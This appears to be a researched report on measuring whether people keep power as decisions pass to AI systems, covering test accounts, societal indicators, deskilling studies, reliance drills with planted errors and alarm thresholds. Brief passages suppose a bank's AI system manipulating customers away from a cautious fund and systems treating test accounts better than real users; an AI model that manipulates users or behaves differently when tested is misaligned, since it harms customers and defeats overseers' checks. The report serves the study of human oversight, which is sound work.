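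If customers have more than two options, a formula from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gives a minimum for how much the results depend on what people pursue. It needs the share of people who attain the goal they pursue, p, and the share who would attain it by chance, q:

d = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Each customer receives one of four funds, so q is 0.25. If 90% of the test accounts receive the fund they asked for, d is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If 25% do, d is zero.

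Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that such figures could be calculated from the logs of a system in use, to monitor the power its users retain. But the formula assumes that all the goals are equally common. If every real customer has come to want the one fund that the system gives everybody, p is 1 and the formula would wrongly give the full 2 bits. The regulator can avoid this mistake by using random requests and making sure that each fund is requested equally often.

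A company might recognise test accounts and treat them better than real customers. A bank could also let customers choose any fund but refuse to let them leave, so the test requests have to include the things that would matter most if people wanted them.

Testers following a script keep asking for an option when the system tries to change their minds, which real customers may not do. If 95% of the testers who insist on the cautious fund get it, but only 40% of the real customers who first ask for it do, the option exists but something is leading people away from it. The system may be manipulating them, or it may be giving them good advice. To find out which, somebody would have to read the conversations and check how the funds performed.

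Nobody can assign a country's preferences at random. But a council that uses an AI system to draft its budget could run the system several times on the same accounts, with made-up consultation results that favour libraries in one run and roads in another. If the drafts are the same, the residents' views have no effect on them, even if the residents are happy with the budget. This test would be very hard to do with a human official, who would remember the previous version. The test would not show whether councillors ever change the draft they receive.

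## What should be tracked as decisions pass to AI, and what would count as an alarm?

A regulator can open test accounts at a bank, but nobody can run such an experiment on every decision that passes to an AI system. So governments and companies also need figures that they can collect every year and that would change if people lost power without minding. Most current figures measure how widely people use AI. More informative ones would require switching the AI off now and then, or making it give wrong answers on purpose.

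### Figures for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP and add a new measure of AI's share. They would also count the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and track how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from humans, how many people have relationships with AI and how deep those relationships are, and how well AI systems can stir emotions or create new ideologies. For the state, they would examine the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They would also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand their own laws.

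None of these figures depends on how satisfied people are. Labour's share of GDP has the longest record. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall to 40% would be hard to dismiss as noise. Such a fall would suggest that production relied less on human work and that workers had lost bargaining power, even if every household had become richer. It would not show who controlled the rest of the income.

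The complexity of legislation seems a weaker guide. A one-page law that lets a ministry's AI system set benefit rates gives away more power than a hundred-page law that specifies the rates and exceptions.

It is also unclear what any of these figures should be. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many social systems offer no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. If AI systems made 30% of a country's major corporate decisions, nobody could say whether that was too many. The researchers' open questions include where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A trend is easier to interpret than a level, since a rise from 10% to 30% shows that AI is making a larger share of the decisions, though not whether people could still reverse the change.

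### What an organisation can record

Moon and Boudreaux, who measure power by looking at which groups can settle a decision, recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in those groups for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, and to track who belongs to the groups over time, because each change may not look catastrophic on its own. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux also recommends watching for changes in how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI's authority covers.

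An office could get much of this from its own records. If an officer approves 600 files in a seven-hour day, she has 42 seconds for each and can hardly be making the decisions herself, even if her job description lists her as the decision-maker.

Override rates are harder to interpret because overriding a good system does harm, so a fall in overrides can mean that people have learned when to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same on diagnostic reasoning as doctors without it (76% and 74%). The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would probably have done better by deferring to it more.

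Hardly anyone collects such figures in a form that outsiders can compare. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and in June 2026 RAND was still developing its "agency audits". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social effects highly speculative, and notes that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects. It reports that 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% about six months earlier, but that figure doesn't distinguish workers who check their spelling with AI from those who approve whatever it proposes.

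| Indicator | Does anyone collect it? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, in national accounts | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Share of workers using AI | Yes, in surveys | Using AI is not the same as deferring to it |
| AI's share of major decisions | No accepted measure | A manager may sign what a system decided |
| Human membership of deciding groups | Many bodies publish their members, but not how far they rely on AI | Members may all follow the same assistant |
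| Override rate | Organisations can log it, but no common standard exists | It falls if the AI improves and also if staff stop looking |
| Unaided ability | In a few fields | People may try harder in a test |
| Time needed to restore human decisions | No accepted measure | A plan may exist only on paper |

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, but it does not require them to keep testing that competence. Margondai and colleagues propose that organisations monitor and report it over time instead of certifying it once.

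### Testing people without the AI

Contentment is less likely to distort a measure of whether a person can do a task alone, because she either manages it or does not. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that helps doctors spot adenomas. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done *without* the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to find adenomas without AI.

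The drop is six percentage points, or roughly a fifth of what the doctors used to find, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as about 6%.

The study did not randomise doctors to AI exposure, and the patients in the two periods differed. The later period included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference would, if anything, have hidden a decline. But other differences may have exaggerated it. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and they had too few examinations to follow each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

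A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the system and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Even allowing for chance, the true relative drop seems unlikely to be as large as the Polish one.

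The results may be compatible. The experienced Norwegians had not found more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and Sánchez reports an earlier trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find small growths. The studies are a good reason to keep measuring doctors' skill, but we can't reliably predict from them how much of it doctors will lose.

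Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Norway's national registry of bowel examinations, which already records how often doctors find polyps. A registry like this could track doctors' unaided skill every year if it recorded whether the AI was on during each examination, and if doctors still did some examinations without it.

Relying on AI may cause experts to lose a skill and keep beginners from acquiring it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Anthropic reports that the assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, and that the assistant saved no significant time. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes it. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers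 who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind and finds effects in both directions. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils, access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

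*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI while studying raised students' scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Excluding students who broke the test's rules did not remove the gain, and part of it remained a week later. The students' own assessment of their knowledge did not rise, so people can presumably also fail to notice when their knowledge declines.

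Monitoring should test how well people do without the AI, not only with it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI took 11.4 minutes on one task, and those with it took 5.9. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the unassisted students could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the assisted students. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, since the weaker solvers had more reason to ask. Even so, the results that people who asked for help achieved with the AI overestimated what they could do without it.

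Ordinary records can even improve while people retain less of what they learn. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on problems AI could solve after ChatGPT came out. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of retention. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, shows that two people can produce the same work with AI even though one uses it to learn and the other to avoid learning. AI-free contests help distinguish between them.

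Fan knows of no system that measures how sustained AI use affects people's unaided ability across a whole population. Fan does not claim that this ability is falling, and nobody can currently know whether it is.

### Which lost skills matter?

Losing a skill does not always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* does not consider people disempowered when they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain access to GPS. The same could be true of the doctors. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. If the AI is always on and works well, patients may be better off even if their doctors have become worse at working without it. The lost skill would matter if the AI failed, or if someone had to judge whether it was still working.

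An individual may also have no use for a skill that her society needs a few people to keep. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. A society can lose knowledge in a similar way. MIT describes an economic model in which people's efforts to learn add to what everyone knows. In the model, very accurate AI gives each person better information and less reason to learn, so the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and below a tipping point it may not recover.

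A test of unaided ability should therefore focus on the skills people need to judge and correct a system. A benefits officer, for example, needs to notice when a payment makes no sense, even if she cannot calculate it in her head.

Margondai and colleagues' test for preference inversion requires that a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided, and discounts or denies that loss. An investigator could ask about her preference, test her without assistance, and check for discounting or denial by asking before the test how well she expects to do.

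| Person | Prefers to delegate | Can no longer do the task | Discounts or denies the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher at 65, who still reads her statements | Yes | No | No | Delegation |
| Satnav driver who knows what she gave up | Yes | Yes | No | Rational delegation |
| Officer who expects to get 80% of files right and gets 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference inversion |
| Officer who misses the work and wants it back | No | Yes | No | Unwelcome loss |

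The test works best on people who *deny* a loss, because their predictions turn out wrong. Deciding that someone *discounts* a loss is more contentious. An officer who admits she has lost the skill but thinks it was never worth much may be right, and an investigator who disagrees again faces the question of when outsiders may overrule people's testimony.

Preference inversion is also narrower than contented disempowerment. It leaves out the satnav driver and a contented customer who could manage her savings but whose bank will not let her. Nobody has shown that this theoretical test identifies a distinct group of people.

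In the same paper, Margondai and colleagues predict that as people delegate more, their unaided performance will hold up for a while and then drop sharply, rather than fall gradually as ordinary accounts of skill decay imply. They warn that averages could hide this pattern. If ten officers each went suddenly from catching 70% of errors to catching 15%, but at different times, a few months apart, the office average would decline smoothly. An organisation would need to track individuals to see the sharp drops.

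### A benefits agency over four years

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 benefit claims a year, and an officer has to approve each decision. Between the first year and the fourth, claimants' average satisfaction rises from 7.4 to 7.8, appeals fall from 310 to 90, and the share of decisions that officers override falls from 12% to 1%.

Better AI would explain all three changes, because with fewer mistakes, claimants would be happier and have less to appeal against, and officers would have less to correct. But the figures would look the same if the letters had become more soothing, claimants had stopped expecting a human to listen, and officers had stopped reading the files.

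The agency therefore adds two tests. Each year it hides 40 deliberately wrong decisions among the real ones and counts how many the officers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises of this kind and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The agency also switches the AI off in one office and measures how long the staff take to return to deciding claims by hand at a normal pace.

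| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Appeals | 310 | 220 | 140 | 90 |
| Decisions overridden | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 70% | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Days to restore manual work | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Although a better AI makes fewer errors, the errors an auditor plants are no harder to spot, so officers as able and attentive as in the first year would still catch about 70% of them. Manual work becomes slower to restore when experienced staff leave, nobody trains their successors, and the old software stops working. Better AI does not in itself cause this.

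The planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones get through. If every override corrects a real error, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, then

AI's error rate = share of decisions overridden ÷ share of errors caught

| | AI's error rate | Errors that officers miss, per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, catching 70% | 12% ÷ 0.70 = 17.1% | 514 |
| Year 4, if officers still caught 70% | 1% ÷ 0.70 = 1.4% | 43 |
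| Year 4, catching 15% | 1% ÷ 0.15 = 6.7% | 567 |

On these figures, the share of AI decisions that are wrong has fallen from 17% to about 7%. But at least as many wrong decisions reach claimants as before, because the officers have almost stopped correcting them. Meanwhile, appeals have fallen by more than two-thirds.

The fall from 28 to 6 in the number of planted errors caught, out of 40, is very unlikely to be chance, so the officers are catching far fewer errors than they did. But 40 planted errors are too few to estimate precisely how many errors the officers miss. In the fourth year the true figure could plausibly be from about 240 to 1,300, and even the low end is several times 43. The agency could narrow this range by having independent experts decide a random sample of finished claims again.

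The agency should also find out why the officers miss so much. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so a failed drill has to be compared with unaided work. The agency could give the same officers twenty old files to review without AI. Officers who do well have stopped checking the AI's work and might benefit from more time per file, while those who do badly need training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Enthusiasm for the system in a staff survey should therefore not reassure the agency.

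The sixty days matter even if the AI never fails. At 10,000 claims a year, about 1,600 people would apply while the agency was preparing to work without it, compared with about 80 in the first year. A supplier that knows how long the agency would need can raise its price or refuse to change how the system weighs evidence. The agency has lost much of its power to stop using the system, and claimants no longer have an officer who might correct a mistake.

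### Setting the alarm

A sensible alarm for contented disempowerment would go off when people's ability to check or reverse decisions falls, even if satisfaction is steady or rising. How well this works depends on what the agency compares each result with.

Suppose a fall of more than 20 points in a year in the share of planted errors caught triggers an investigation. In the table, the share falls by 15, 20 and 20 points, so the alarm never goes off. If the alarm is instead set to go off when the share is more than 20 points below the first year's, it goes off in the third year. A fixed baseline catches slow drift, and for a single organisation it partly provides the reference point that Kulveit and colleagues could not find for whole societies.

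People will dispute the baseline, often with good reason. The officers of the first year missed nearly a third of the planted errors, and before the AI arrived they may have been slow, or harsher on some claimants than on others. That year is still useful for comparison, even though it wasn't ideal. If the agency later decides it needs fewer skilled officers, it can lower the threshold, but it should do so openly and give its reasons. The best time to choose a threshold is before the handover, while the people choosing it still know what the work involves.

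Some alarms will be false. Suppose 100 agencies run these tests, and at ten of them the staff can no longer check the AI. If the tests flag eight of those ten and wrongly flag nine of the other 90, nine of the 17 alarms will be false. An alarm should therefore lead to small, reversible steps, such as a second drill, a recheck of finished claims or some practice without the AI. A single poor result would not justify closing down a system that serves people well.

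RAND's idea of a minimum human presence needs less interpretation. If a rule requires three people who can each stop a decision and there are only two, the organisation has broken it. But three people who approve everything would still satisfy the rule.

### How these tests go wrong

People whose jobs depend on an indicator have a reason to improve it without improving what it measures. A manager with a target for overrides can meet it by asking officers to make trivial corrections, such as moving a few commas. In drills that test whether staff catch planted errors, whoever plants the errors can make them obvious, and staff can warn each other that a drill is under way. Hunter and colleagues worry that some people will avoid the drills by using AI systems their employer does not monitor. They also expect some to become too suspicious and reject good advice. An agency should therefore check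 how often officers overturn correct decisions as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

Drills can do harm too. A planted error that nobody catches could leave a claimant without her rent money, so the auditors need to withdraw it before the decision takes effect. Staff may dislike working for an employer who tries to trick them. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for a live drill. They call for a separate training environment, but people may behave differently there.

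The burden of practice varies widely. If the agency decided 5% of its claims by hand, at 90 minutes each instead of 10, it would need about 670 extra hours a year, less than half of one officer's time. In medicine, the burden would fall on patients. On the figures Zhou cites, switching the AI off for 100 patients would leave about eight with an adenoma that doctors would otherwise have found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that forcing people to work unaided sacrifices some of the benefit they wanted from AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more valuable the thing a rule makes people give up, the harder they will try to get round it.

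Margondai and colleagues describe a simpler design, in which a doctor records her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Each case then also tests her unaided skill, and the patient still gets the benefit of the AI. In an experiment they cite, people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, but they found such designs more effort and liked them less. A company that judged its products by user ratings would probably remove this feature.

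The people who run the tests may also come to depend on AI. Hunter and colleagues suggest having the AI produce the planted mistakes itself, which is quick and cheap. But if it cannot recognise some kind of error, it may never plant one, and an auditor who relies on the same system would not notice the omission. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that auditing and challenging AI decisions require the expertise that delegation erodes. In Sahoo's simulations, the usual safeguards only postpone an irreversible loss from 15–20 years to 25–35. The model is speculative and these figures are not a forecast, but the worry is reasonable, because someone who has never decided a claim by hand will struggle to invent a convincing wrong decision.

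Monitors can also get used to the changes they are meant to track. A director who joins the agency in the fourth year may think that 60 days is the normal time it takes to restore manual work. To guard against this, the agency could seal a set of files in the first year, with the right answers and the pass mark, and test officers on some of them every year. It could also invite inspectors from an agency that still decides claims by hand. Both precautions weaken with time. The law changes, so someone has to revise the old files, and if every agency automates in the same few years, no agency will be left to send inspectors. The agency could then pay a few people to keep deciding claims by hand, but it would have to start while it still had somebody who could teach them.
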